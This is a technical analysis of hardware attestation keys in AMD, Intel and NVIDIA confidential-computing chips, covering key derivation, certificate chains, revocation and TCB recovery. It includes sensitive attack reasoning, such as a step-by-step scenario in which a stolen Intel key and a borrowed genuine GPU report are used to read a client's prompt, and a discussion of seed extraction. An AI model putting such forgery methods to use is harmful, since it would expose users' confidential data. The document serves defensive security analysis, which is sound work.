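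Old keys also make updates easier for the operator. The security processor keeps track of three TCB versions: the current one is what it is running, the committed one is the limit below which the operator cannot roll back, and the reported one is what it uses to derive the VCEK. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a slide presentation from AMD, states the rule that connects them:

reported ≤ committed ≤ current.

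An operator can install new firmware provisionally, test it, and then either commit to it or go back. In AMD's example, a machine moves from version 1.51.1 to 1.51.21, and until the operator commits, 1.51.1 is the only other version it will accept. During the trial, the machine does not use a VCEK for any version newer than the committed one. After committing, the operator can set the reported version lower so that the old VCEK signs reports until customers have fetched certificates for the new one.

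As a result, a valid signature for an old version may come from a fully updated server or from an attacker who copied the old key years ago. Verifiers therefore have to refuse old versions, and they have to apply their minimum to the reported version as well as the committed one, because the VCEK depends only on the reported version. Powell's slides suggest using the committed version to check that the platform has the necessary fixes, and the reported version to find the right certificate. A forger who has the key for version 3 can pass that check by writing "committed: 4, reported: 3" in a report, and the signature will be valid.

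### The latch on the fuses

The scheme also requires that no firmware running after the boot ROM can read the seed. AMD has not published how it enforces this, so the best account comes from Shen and Qin, who reverse-engineered the Milan boot process. The boot ROM copies the secret fuses into its working memory and then sets a hardware latch that blocks further reads. Software cannot clear the latch; only a full power cycle can, and the boot ROM sets it again at the next start. When Shen and Qin tried to read the fuses after the latch was set, they got only zeros. The boot ROM also erases the chain values above the current version before it starts the boot loader.

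The CEK never had this protection. The boot ROM passes the CEK's secret to later firmware in a readable buffer because the SEV firmware needs that secret to derive the CEK.

The latch blocks reads but not writes, and Shen and Qin's BadFuse attack exploited this to recover the seed. Their findings apply to Milan, and AMD may protect the fuses differently in later generations.

### From AMD's root key to the VCEK

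On AMD servers, the certified key, called the VCEK, is itself the attestation key, whereas on Intel servers the certified key signs a statement about a separate attestation key, which signs the quote. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) places two keys above the VCEK.

| Key | Type | Certificate valid for | What it signs |
|---|---|---|---|
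| AMD Root Key (ARK) | RSA, 4,096 bits | 25 years | The ASK certificate |
| AMD SEV Key (ASK) | RSA, 4,096 bits | 25 years | VCEK certificates |
| VCEK | ECDSA, P-384 | 7 years | Attestation reports |

The Milan, Genoa and Turin product lines each have their own root key, and the Siena processors share Genoa's. Buhren and colleagues found that the security processor also uses the root public key to check the firmware it loads at start-up, after comparing that key with a hash in the boot ROM. Anyone who stole the private root key could therefore certify chips that do not exist and sign malicious boot loaders for real ones.

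AMD's Key Distribution System (KDS) issues the VCEK certificates over the internet. The operator or the verifier sends the chip's ID and a set of version numbers, and the KDS returns a certificate that contains the matching public key, the ID and the version numbers. The verifier compares these with the report. The host can store the certificate and let the VM send it with the report, so that each client doesn't have to request it.

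The KDS creates each certificate when the request arrives and does not store it. This allows operators to fetch certificates before they need them. When AMD announces a security fix, an operator can request the certificate for the next version ahead of its release, so the new firmware can attest as soon as it is running. (The specification is inconsistent here, since it also lists a version number above the latest release as an error.)

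AMD does not describe how the KDS finds the public key. In a request, the boot loader and SEV firmware numbers can each go up to 127 and the microcode number up to 255, so these three alone allow about four million combinations for each chip. AMD is unlikely to have calculated all those keys in the factory. It almost certainly keeps each chip's seed, or a value from high up in its chain, from which it can compute both the private and public VCEK. Users of AMD servers therefore depend on AMD to guard these secrets, as users of Intel servers depend on Intel to guard its own.

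Issuing certificates on request also weakens expiry as a safeguard, because the seven years run from the date of the request, not from the release of the firmware. Unless AMD refuses to issue certificates for a particular chip or firmware version, someone with an old stolen VCEK can request a new certificate valid for another seven years.

AMD publishes a revocation list for each product. Such lists normally identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number, but AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. AMD could use the list to revoke the ASK, and with it every chip in the product line, but apparently cannot use it to revoke just one chip. To exclude a particular chip, a verifier has to check the ID in the chip's certificate.

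### A key that AMD holds for the cloud provider

Since firmware version 1.54, from late 2022, AMD has offered an alternative, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). It is also an ECDSA P-384 key that depends on the version numbers, but its seed comes from AMD rather than the chip. According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), AMD keeps a 256-bit seed for each combination of cloud provider and product line. All of a provider's Milan servers at the same version therefore have the same VLEK.

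AMD's firmware specification describes how the key reaches a server:

1. The cloud provider, which has enrolled with AMD, sends the KDS a chip's ID and a TCB version.
2. The KDS runs the hash chain from the provider's seed down to that version. AMD calls the result a hashstick.
3. The KDS encrypts the hashstick with a transport key, which it derives from a secret unique to that chip, and sends it to the provider.
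4. The provider's hypervisor passes the encrypted hashstick to the security processor. The hypervisor cannot read it.
5. The security processor derives the same transport key, checks that nobody has altered the package, decrypts it and keeps the hashstick in internal memory.

The encrypted part of the package is 384 bytes, just enough for eight 48-byte values. This suggests that the package holds one value for each of the eight version numbers, as in the VCEK's derivation, and that the firmware can also compute older VLEKs. The version in the package must match the server's reported version. If the reported version changes, or if the operator shuts down the SEV-SNP firmware, the security processor deletes the VLEK and the provider has to load it again.

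A VLEK certificate chains to the same root key as a VCEK certificate, but through a different intermediate key, the ASVK. It contains the cloud provider's name instead of the chip's ID, so a client can confirm that AMD issued the key to a particular provider, which it can't do with a VCEK certificate. A VM can normally choose which of the two keys signs its report, but the hypervisor can prevent it from using the VCEK.

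Because the provider's servers share a VLEK, an attacker who extracted it from one server could sign reports that appear to come from any server in the provider's fleet for that product line. Verifiers could reject a stolen VCEK by excluding one chip, but they could not reject a stolen VLEK without also rejecting the honest servers that use it.

The VLEK still depends on the server's fused secret. AMD says only that the transport key comes from a secret unique to the chip. Shen and Qin are more specific and describe the VCEK as the secure channel for delivering the VLEK, so the VLEK is only as safe as the VCEK. AMD could presumably give a provider a new VLEK seed without replacing any hardware, but the same fused secret would protect the new key on its way to each server. Someone who had extracted that secret and intercepted the delivery could probably decrypt the new key.

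### Version numbers or firmware hashes

The VCEK depends on the version number in the firmware's header, not on the firmware's code, and only AMD's signature connects the two. If an attacker gets the boot ROM to accept other code, that code can carry any version number. If the number is 255, the boot ROM does no hashing in the first chain and passes on values from the top, from which the attacker can compute the key for every version AMD could release.

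Buhren and colleagues propose to use a hash of the code in place of the version number, as in DICE, the standard that Intel is preparing to use for TDX quotes. The boot ROM would compute

next secret = F(seed, H(code)).

Malicious code would then receive a secret that depends on its own hash. That secret would differ from the one AMD's firmware receives, and AMD would never have certified a key derived from it. An attacker who broke into the security processor therefore still could not forge a report from genuine firmware.

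Hashing the code does not stop every attack. If the attacker exploits a bug in genuine firmware after the boot ROM has measured it, the secret in memory is the genuine one, and AMD has to issue a fix, as it does today. An attacker who reads the seed directly can compute the secret for any firmware, since the hashes of AMD's releases are easy to calculate from the published files.

The change would also remove much of what AMD built into the VCEK. The secrets for two releases would be unrelated, so new firmware could not compute the old key, sign as the older version or recover data that a VM had encrypted under it. Every release would change the key, however small the update, whereas today AMD can publish several releases under one version number. Shen and Qin also list the loss of rollback and shared version numbers. Operators could not fetch certificates for future versions either, because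 the keys would depend on hashes of code that has not been written. DICE usually avoids this by having each layer certify the next on the device, but the verifier then needs a list of acceptable hashes instead of just a minimum version number.

Shen and Qin also suggest a smaller change, mixing in the public key that verified the firmware when deriving the chip keys. Firmware signed by AMD would keep its chain of versions, with rollback and early certificates, while firmware that an attacker signed with another key would be on a separate branch. This would not stop an attacker who made the boot ROM skip the signature check while AMD's key was still in place, but mixing in a hash of the code would.

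Any of these changes would have to be in the boot ROM, so AMD could make them only in new chips. It has kept version numbers on Turin.

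## NVIDIA: GPU identity keys and their link to the processor's attestation

The GPUs in an inference server have their own firmware and memory, so NVIDIA gives each one its own identity key and attestation report. The Hopper-generation H100 was the first GPU with this feature, and NVIDIA released the software for it in July 2023.

### A private key in the fuses

For each H100, NVIDIA burns the private half of a 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair into the chip's fuses and certifies the public half. According to NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacturing.

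Intel keeps a copy of each processor's provisioning secret, and AMD almost certainly keeps something equivalent. If NVIDIA does what Nertney describes, a thief who broke into its records wouldn't find any GPU's private key. The thief could still do great damage by using the private keys of NVIDIA's certificate authority to certify GPUs that don't exist. Outsiders can't check that NVIDIA destroyed its copies of the GPUs' private keys.

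The identity key doesn't sign attestation reports. The GPU derives an attestation key at each full reset, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied the H100 from outside by instrumenting NVIDIA's driver, capturing its messages and comparing them with the company's patents. They describe the GPU as mixing a fused secret K with measurements M of its firmware. In the notation used above for Intel and AMD,

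attestation key = G(F(K, M)).

The attestation key stays the same across resets and changes when the firmware changes, at least if the change affects M. Buhren and colleagues proposed something similar for AMD, whose keys depend on version numbers. But the identity key stays the same through every update, so anyone who extracted it could create an attestation key, certify it for any firmware NVIDIA has released or will release, and sign reports with it.

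### From power-on to an encrypted session

The GPU uses secure boot, which refuses firmware without a valid NVIDIA signature, and measured boot, which records hashes of the firmware the GPU loads. On the H100, a small controller called the Foundation Security Processor starts first. Its boot ROM checks its firmware, and on some boards a separate Microchip controller also checks it. The GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources, starts next, followed by a security controller called SEC2. The driver supplies much of the firmware and places it in unprotected memory, but the GPU checks the firmware's signature before running it.

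The driver runs inside the confidential VM and opens a session with the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard by which a device proves its identity and agrees on encryption keys. They perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each sends the other a public value and both compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper can't work out from those values. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* explains that the GPU signs its firmware measurement together with its Diffie-Hellman parameters. A hostile host between the VM and the GPU therefore can't substitute its own values for the GPU's without invalidating the signature.

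The driver and an H100 use the shared secret to derive 44 keys, 32 of which protect bulk copies between the processor and the GPU. The processor blocks the GPU from reading the VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts data into a shared buffer. The GPU copies the data into a protected region of its own memory and decrypts it there.

Gu and colleagues found gaps in this protection. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU System Processor but leaves most of the surrounding metadata readable, including the pointers that mark which command comes next. A hostile host could change these pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands, although it couldn't read or rewrite the commands themselves. Attestation wouldn't detect this interference, because the firmware would still match its expected hashes. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

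### Checking the GPU's report

The verifier, which can run inside the VM or on a remote server, starts with a chain of five certificates. Gu and colleagues captured this chain from an H100. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one.

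Next, the verifier uses OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol) to check with NVIDIA's status server that the certificates are still valid. This check matters more for GPUs than for AMD processors, whose chip certificates last seven years. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for two Blackwell GPUs, the certificate chain expires on December 31, 9999, the standard value for a certificate with no expiry date. If NVIDIA's production certificates are the same, a stolen identity key stays usable until NVIDIA revokes the key's certificate.

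The verifier then checks the report's signature and challenge. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* also lists a check that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report. Without this check, an attestation key certified for one firmware version could sign a report about another.

Last, the verifier compares the report's measurements (up to 64) with the values NVIDIA expects. NVIDIA publishes these values in signed files called reference integrity manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. If NVIDIA revokes a manifest's certificate, its own verification service rejects GPUs that rely on that manifest.

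A genuine GPU can fail this comparison. NVIDIA has a repair procedure for Hopper GPUs that permanently disables faulty memory channels by programming fuses after the chip has left the factory. The repair changes the measurements, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognise the new values as legitimate. (This shows that some fuses remain writable in the field. It doesn't show that anyone can write a new identity key.)

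Most users probably leave these steps to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which NVIDIA calls the primary method. The service returns a signed token with the result. It also stores each challenge for 24 hours and rejects a repeat from the same GPU, although Nertney notes that each server instance stores only the challenges it has handled itself. A customer can run the verifier locally instead, but the verifier still needs manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its key, publishes the expected measurements and often checks the GPU's measurements against them.

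### Six certificate levels in the network chips

NVIDIA has documented the certificates for its network chips in more detail than those for its GPUs. *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a six-level certificate chain for a network adapter, and *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes the same structure for a network processor.

| Level | When NVIDIA or the chip creates it | Where the chip keeps it |
|---|---|---|
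| L1 to L3 | Before boot, as part of the device's software image | In the image |
| L4 | During manufacturing | Write-protected memory |
| L5 | At boot | Volatile memory, which loses its contents without power |
| L6 | At boot | Volatile memory |

L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware that NVIDIA can update. L6 contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards, and L6's private key signs the measurements. An update can therefore change L5 and L6, but not L4, which is written at the factory. L1 to L3 come with the image, so NVIDIA could presumably ship new versions, but these would have to chain to the existing L4.

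Both chips also have spare slots where a customer can install another certificate chain. NVIDIA doesn't specify there whether such a chain would certify a new key or an existing one. By contrast, the external roots of trust, which are separate security controllers in NVIDIA's systems, accept attestation certificates only from NVIDIA, according to its *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026).

Each of the switch trays that connect GPUs across a rack has a TPM, a standard security chip. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates*, a provisioning authority at the manufacturing site certifies the TPM's identity. An intermediate authority held at NVIDIA's headquarters certifies the provisioning authority, and NVIDIA's common root certifies the intermediate authority. Someone who stole a provisioning authority's key could create convincing identities without access to the root key.

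The GPU's five certificates don't map neatly onto these six levels. NVIDIA has confirmed that the GPU's identity key is in fuses and certifies the attestation key, and that "one or more" intermediate certificates sit above it. The number five comes from the chain that Gu and colleagues captured. Neither Nertney nor Gu and colleagues explain whether K in the formula above is the identity key or a separate fused value, or exactly which measurements go into M. Gu and colleagues write that only SEC2 can access the identity key, but don't explain how the hardware enforces this. NVIDIA's own sources are inconsistent about whether SEC2 or the Foundation Security Processor performs attestation. Without these details, it is hard to judge how much an attacker who controls the GPU's firmware could learn.

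### Why a client needs two roots

A GPU in confidential mode is only part of a TEE. The processor runs the driver that sends data to the GPU and holds the session keys, as well as the software that first decrypts the user's prompt. *C8s*, a 2026 design for running groups of confidential VMs, calls the processor the "attestation trust anchor" for this reason. Intel likewise warns that attesting only the GPU isn't a complete solution.

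The processor's report contains the measurement of the VM, and the GPU's report contains the measurements of the GPU's firmware. Neither report includes the other's measurements. Intel and AMD also don't certify NVIDIA's chips, or vice versa, so a client of an ordinary GPU server needs a root certificate from Intel or AMD for the VM and one from NVIDIA for the GPU.

Intel Trust Authority, the verification service that Cohere uses, can check both the TDX quote and the GPU's evidence. It verifies the quote itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service and puts NVIDIA's signed result inside its own token. If NVIDIA's service is down, the client gets no token unless Intel uses a local GPU verifier.

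### What ties the two reports together

Designers can link the reports in several ways, which provide different assurances.

The simplest way to link the GPU's attestation to the processor's is to send both chips the same challenge. This shows that both reports are recent, but a relay could pass the challenge to a GPU in another building.

A designer can also put the GPU's report into the processor's report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that does this through the quote's user data field, the same field that carries the hash d in the earlier example. The field holds only 64 bytes, far too few for a GPU report with dozens of hashes, so in practice it has to contain a hash. If R is the GPU's report, the formula becomes

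d = H(n, pk, R).

The processor's signature now covers R. It shows that software in the VM had this GPU report and included it, but not that the GPU is attached to the VM.

The SPDM session provides that last link. The driver can identify the GPU because the GPU signed its side of the key exchange. If the measured VM image contains a trustworthy driver and a verifier that rejects unattested GPUs, a client can infer that the prompt will reach a genuine GPU. The client never sees this session, so it relies on the processor's report to show that the right software is managing it.

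The VM checks the GPU, but neither Nertney nor Gu and colleagues describe the GPU checking the VM. The GPU will set up a session with any software that implements the protocol.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, defines a format for combined attestation results. An optional field records whether the parts are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". A client should release secrets only if the verifier has established that all the parts are bound and trusted, so a token that merely contains two successful results isn't sufficient.

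### A genuine GPU report beside a forged CPU report

Suppose an attacker has extracted the attestation key of one Intel server that is still in good standing. The attacker runs an inference service on an ordinary, unprotected machine and wants to read a client's prompt.

1. The client sends its challenge n. The attacker generates a key pair outside any TEE and keeps the private key. Call the public key pk′.
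2. The attacker passes n to a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, which can be in a different machine. The GPU returns a valid report R.
3. The attacker writes a CPU report with the measurement m that the client expects and acceptable version numbers v. They compute d = H(n, pk′, R) and sign the report with the stolen key.
4. The client checks both reports, finds nothing wrong, and encrypts its prompt to pk′.

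The attacker can now read the prompt, even though NVIDIA's certificate chain is valid, the GPU's firmware matches the manifests, and both challenges are fresh. Including R in the CPU report does not prevent this, because whoever holds the CPU's attestation key also chooses what goes into the field containing R.

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes how the TEE.fail attack "borrowed" a GPU's report in this way. The attacker doesn't have to run the model on the genuine GPU. If they do run it there, with the driver outside a TEE, the GPU will encrypt its traffic correctly, but the attacker will hold the session keys.

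If the GPU signed a statement about the VM it was serving, it would be harder for an attacker to borrow a report from somebody else's GPU. An attacker with their own GPU would still succeed, because the GPU would have to get its information about the VM from the CPU's report, and a forged CPU report would pass the GPU's checks just as it passes the client's. A client could also keep a list of which GPUs belong to which server, but that wouldn't stop an operator who has both the server and its GPUs.

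Theft of a GPU's identity key is also serious. A malicious operator could use the key to connect a fake device that passes attestation, and a genuine VM would send that device the prompt. Because the client relies on both the processor's and the GPU's root of trust, an attacker needs to break only one of them.

### What Blackwell changes

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. In a 2023 white paper, Nertney promised encrypted transfers between H100s, but the first software releases supported only one GPU per confidential VM. A later mode, Protected PCIe, supports several. Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA presentation, report that this mode encrypts traffic between the processor and each GPU but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. Someone who could tap the links or switches inside such a server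 could read the data the GPUs exchange.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware. Asad and Grunseid measured a small slowdown on B200 GPUs that grew with the traffic over these encrypted links, so a large model lost less throughput on four GPUs than on eight. NVIDIA has not announced a software update that adds NVLink encryption to H100 servers already in use.

Whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory is less certain. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption as new in the B100, another Blackwell GPU, but its researchers had no B100 in confidential mode to test. Asad and Grunseid also describe data in GPU memory as encrypted, but the encrypted boundaries they measured are the PCIe and NVLink connections and the command channel. The H100's memory is unencrypted, but NVIDIA considers it safe from ordinary interposers because it is in the same package as the GPU.

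Intel Trust Authority now accepts evidence from up to eight Hopper or Blackwell GPUs in one request and returns a result for each, plus an overall verdict. The verdict combines the checks of individual GPUs, but Intel doesn't describe it as proof that the GPUs are connected to one another. The draft by Kostal and colleagues assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, so it doesn't cover running a model across several GPUs, as many inference services do with their largest models.

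A further change, Trusted I/O, would let a GPU read and write a VM's private memory directly, without the shared buffers. Trusted components on the processor's side would authenticate the GPU and control its access, so less would depend on the driver. Blackwell's hardware should support this, but Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver release 590 still used the buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Linux added initial support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026. Trusted I/O would strengthen the connection between a real processor and a real GPU, but it wouldn't expose the forgery above, because that forgery involved no confidential VM.

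None of this work replaces the GPU's fused identity. Intel's sample Blackwell results include the same kind of certificate and firmware checks that NVIDIA describes for Hopper, but they don't show how a Blackwell GPU derives its attestation key.

### Vera Rubin and a single vendor

Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's next platform, was in production by mid-2026. Its NVL72 version combines 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors in one rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus across the processors, the GPUs and the NVLink network. NVIDIA designed the Vera processor itself and gave it confidential computing features. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that this makes a rack-wide TEE possible.

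| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor that hosts the VM | Usually Intel or AMD | Intel in the systems described here | NVIDIA's Vera |
| Processor to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Unencrypted in Protected PCIe mode | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Companies whose roots a client needs | NVIDIA and the processor's maker | NVIDIA and Intel | Probably NVIDIA alone |

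If NVIDIA made both the processor and the GPU, a key stolen from an Intel or AMD server would no longer help an attacker forge the processor's half of the attestation evidence. But a client would have to trust NVIDIA for both halves, and a serious failure in its certificate authority could affect both at once.

Vera processors and Rubin GPUs may not share a root certificate, even though NVIDIA makes both. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists a platform identity root with intermediate certificates for the Vera Rubin switch tray, while NVIDIA lists a device root separately. The announcements of the new platform don't explain how a Vera processor derives its attestation key, or how the reports from 36 processors and 72 GPUs refer to one another. Until NVIDIA publishes those details, a client can't tell whether an attacker could pair a forged Vera report with a genuine Rubin report,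 as an attacker can with a forged Intel report and a genuine H100 report.

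## What software can renew and what it cannot

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all let some keys change after a chip leaves the factory, and people often call any such change "key rotation". Strictly, rotation means replacing a key with a new one that holders of the old key cannot compute. People use the term for five operations, which repair different leaks.

| Operation | Who performs it | Leak it repairs | What stays the same |
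|---|---|---|---|
| New session or attestation key | Software or firmware on the server | A stolen session key | The keys that certify the new one |
| TCB recovery | The vendor releases a fix, the operator installs it, and verifiers reject the old version | A stolen key that belongs to one firmware version | The fused secret |
| New vendor root certificate | The vendor creates it and every verifier installs it | A stolen signing key of the vendor's certificate authority | Every key on the chip |
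| Revocation | The vendor publishes a list and verifiers apply it | None, though verifiers stop accepting the stolen key | Every key on the chip |
| Replacement of the fused secret | The manufacturer, in practice by supplying a new chip | A stolen fused secret | Nothing |

Replacing the session key is a complete repair, because the next client takes the new public key from a fresh report and never uses the old one. Replacing the attestation key is only a partial repair. On an Intel server, the PCK's signature on the old attestation key remains valid, and Intel's revocation lists cover PCK certificates and the certificates above them, not attestation keys. To stop a thief who has the old attestation key, Intel has to revoke the PCK certificate or declare its version out of date.

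Replacing a vendor root certificate would be laborious, but it wouldn't require changing the chips' secrets. If someone stole the private key behind Intel's root, Intel could create another root, issue new certificates for the same PCKs and ask every verifier to delete the old root. AMD's chips also use the root key to check firmware, so if that key were stolen, chips already in servers would keep accepting malicious firmware signed with it.

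### Intel's TCB recovery, step by step

Intel numbers its TCB recoveries. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, number 19 began on May 13, 2025, number 20 on August 12, 2025, and number 21 on February 10, 2026. On a Xeon server, a recovery that includes new microcode normally goes like this:

1. Intel discloses the flaw, releases the fix and signs new TCB information that marks older versions as out of date.
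2. The operator installs the fix.
3. When the server boots with microcode of a higher SVN, the microcode generates a random platform key for that SVN, shares it among the server's processors and prepares a new platform manifest.
4. The operator registers the server again, and Intel issues a PCK certificate for the new version.
5. Verifiers download the new TCB information and stop accepting quotes from the old version.

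Some fixes are much easier to install than others. An operator can replace the TDX module while the machine is running, if the hypervisor supports it. For some microcode updates, the operator has to close every SGX enclave, run an instruction that raises the recorded SVN, and start the enclaves again. Other fixes come only in a new BIOS, which the server's manufacturer has to release first. Intel generally limits recoveries to two a year.

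The new platform key is random, but an AMD chip's next key comes from a hash chain that the fused seed already determines. Both designs shut out a thief who has only the key for an old version.

However, a TCB recovery doesn't always change the keys. Recovery number 21 applied only to TDX and required only a new TDX module. Intel requires a new registration when a recovery affects other firmware, but not when it affects the TDX module alone. The platform keys therefore stay the same, and the PCK apparently does too. Although the recovery fixed the module's flaws, someone who had stolen a server's PCK before February 2026 could still write the new module's version number into a forged quote and sign for it with the old key.

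AMD leaves more of the checking to the verifier, because its certificate service provides certificates, their certificate chain and a revocation list, but no signed statement of which firmware versions are current. When AMD fixes a flaw and raises a version number, each verifier has to raise the minimum version it accepts. NVIDIA publishes new reference measurements and can revoke the manifest for the old firmware.

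### Up to a year to install the fix

If verifiers enforced a recovery immediately, they would reject every server whose operator had not yet updated it. Intel warns that this could deny service to a large share of a verifier's users, so it allows a grace period.

Intel publishes the new TCB information on the day of disclosure, but a verifier receives it that day only if it requests the "early" version or a specific recovery number. The default "standard" version follows 12 months later, so verifiers that use the default will not enforce the February 2026 recovery until February 10, 2027.

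Beekman (2025) writes in *Act now* that different valid versions of the TCB information used to be at most six weeks apart. Intel extended this to as much as six months for the TCB recovery of March 2024 and to 12 months for that of November 2024. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software and reported a resulting security problem to Intel in September 2024. All the versions carried valid Intel signatures, so a verifier that relied on the root certificate alone couldn't determine which was the latest. A cloud provider could delay a security update for a year and show customers the older TCB information without their being able to notice.

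In April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of recent recovery numbers, which verifiers can compare with the number in the TCB information they receive. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by the forum moderator Scott_R_Intel, explains that verifiers can now also request a recovery between the early and standard versions. The list solves the problem Beekman describes, but only for verifiers that make the comparison.

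Intel's own verification service, Intel Trust Authority, is stricter by default. According to Intel's *Platform TCB*, it applies each recovery immediately and lets the customer decide how long to accept an outdated server. One of Intel's sample policies accepts such a server until seven months after the date of its TCB level.

Forgeries made with a stolen key still pass during the grace period. If someone steals a PCK just before Intel discloses the flaw that exposed it, a verifier that uses the default setting could accept the thief's quotes for 12 months, plus up to 30 days if it refreshes its cache only when the old material expires. Intel can shorten this period by revoking the certificate if it knows about the theft.

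Intel also eventually stops providing recoveries for a processor as it ages. Once the processor's regular servicing period ends, Intel may offer further fixes only for a fee. Intel no longer allows the processor any positive attestation result starting with the first recovery after its servicing lifetime ends.

### How each vendor revokes a key

Intel can revoke a server's PCK certificate or a processor's registration certificate. The server can recover only from the first kind of revocation, through a factory reset and a new registration.

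In November 2025 Intel used its PCK revocation list against a program that researchers had built to forge quotes with a genuine key. Intel asked verifiers to use a copy of the list downloaded after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9. The researchers' sample verification tool included an older copy and continued to accept the forgeries. Intel didn't mention registration certificates in its announcement.

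This case was easy because the researchers had told the public about the key. A thief who forged quotes to deceive a few chosen victims might never give Intel a reason to investigate.

AMD's revocation list can't identify individual chips, so verifiers would need to learn a compromised chip's ID some other way and block it themselves. Even if AMD stopped issuing certificates for that chip, a thief who had already saved one could use it until it expired. NVIDIA should be able to exclude a single GPU more quickly, through the status server that verifiers already check.

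### What the thief took

TCB recovery works best when the attacker has a version-specific key, such as one PCK or one VCEK. It can work even if the underlying flaw isn't fixed. Shen and Qin found that an attacker can still load a flawed early boot loader on a Milan processor, because the boot ROM accepts old versions and can't be changed. AMD dealt with this in 2021 by raising the boot loader's version number. The attacker can still run code on the security processor, but gets keys only for the lowest version, which a careful verifier rejects.

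A thief who has the fused secret can also compute the keys for higher version numbers, so raising the version number doesn't keep the thief out. Shen and Qin told AMD in April 2026 that they could extract the Milan seed. AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, since the attack started from a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. But AMD's repair of that vulnerability worked only because the seed was still secret. This attack reveals the seed and so exposes more than old keys, which means the earlier disclosure is not an adequate answer.

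The remaining possibility is a hardware weakness that lets an attacker extract the renewed key the same way as the old one. Memory interposers are the main example. Intel's threat model excludes them, so it doesn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (Intel, 2025). Intel kept this position after *TEE.fail* (2025) extended the attack to servers with newer DDR5 memory. An optional integrity mode on some recent Xeons gives more protection against interposers that redirect memory accesses, but Intel doesn't claim that it stops interposers that only read memory.

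In such a case, a new key helps only if the attacker no longer has access to the machine. In the forum thread *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a user named Elod asked Intel whether an operator could combine re-provisioning with a physical audit and then lock the server away. Elod was worried about second-hand processors, since a previous owner could have extracted the key months before the sale. The question received no public reply.

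Intel's documentation suggests that the plan could work. Intel would revoke the old PCK certificate, and the operator would secure the room, perform a factory reset and register the server again. The thief would then have a key that verifiers reject and no way to get the next one. This assumes that the thief never obtained a processor's hardware key, and that whoever relies on the server trusts the people guarding the room.

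### The argument against remote repair

The case of a leaked fused secret is the hardest, and the argument that software can't repair it has four premises:

1. Nobody can usefully rewrite the fused secret after manufacture.
2. Every attestation key descends from that secret.
3. The manufacturer recognises a chip only by what it enrolled at the factory.
4. After the secret leaks, software sent to the chip from outside has nothing that the attacker lacks.

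It follows that no update alone lets a verifier tell the chip from someone who has copied its secret.

Premise 4 does most of the work. Let K be the fused secret, U the update, r any random numbers the chip generates and x the verifier's messages. Whatever the chip sends back is the result of some procedure A(K, U, r, x). The attacker has K. The vendor sends U to all its customers, and if it encrypts a special copy for this one chip, the chip's decryption key comes from K. (AMD once encrypted some of its Milan firmware, but the key at the top of that scheme is the same in every Milan processor.) Anyone can generate random numbers. The attacker can therefore run A on an ordinary computer and send replies with the same probabilities as the chip's, so that

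Pr[verifier accepts the chip] = Pr[verifier accepts the copy].

If an attacker has copied a chip's fused secret, a verifier can't distinguish the copy from the chip by any test that relies only on that secret. The verifier needs evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as a second secret the attacker hasn't read, a record from before the leak, or a check by someone at the machine.

### If the fuses could be rewritten

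Intel says its key fuses "can't be changed after manufacture", but on AMD's Milan, Shen and Qin could program individual bits of the seed from software, through an interface AMD intended for server manufacturers' settings. The chip has error-correction and checksum features that could detect such changes, but AMD left them switched off.

A fuse can change only from 0 to 1, so nobody can restore a bit that is already 1. There is still room for a new secret. A random 256-bit seed s contains about 128 zeros. Suppose the chip picks a random 256-bit number r and programs a fuse wherever r has a 1. The new seed is

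s′ = s OR r,

in which each former zero has an even chance of having become a 1. Someone who knows s would have to search about 2¹²⁸ possibilities to find s′, which is infeasible. This would work only once. If s′ leaked as well, a second attempt would start with about 64 zeros, and a well-funded attacker might be able to search 2⁶⁴ possibilities.

So firmware could, in principle, give a Milan chip a new secret that the attacker doesn't know. Without a further step, though, this would make matters worse, because AMD's service would keep issuing certificates for keys derived from s, and only the attacker could still sign with those keys.

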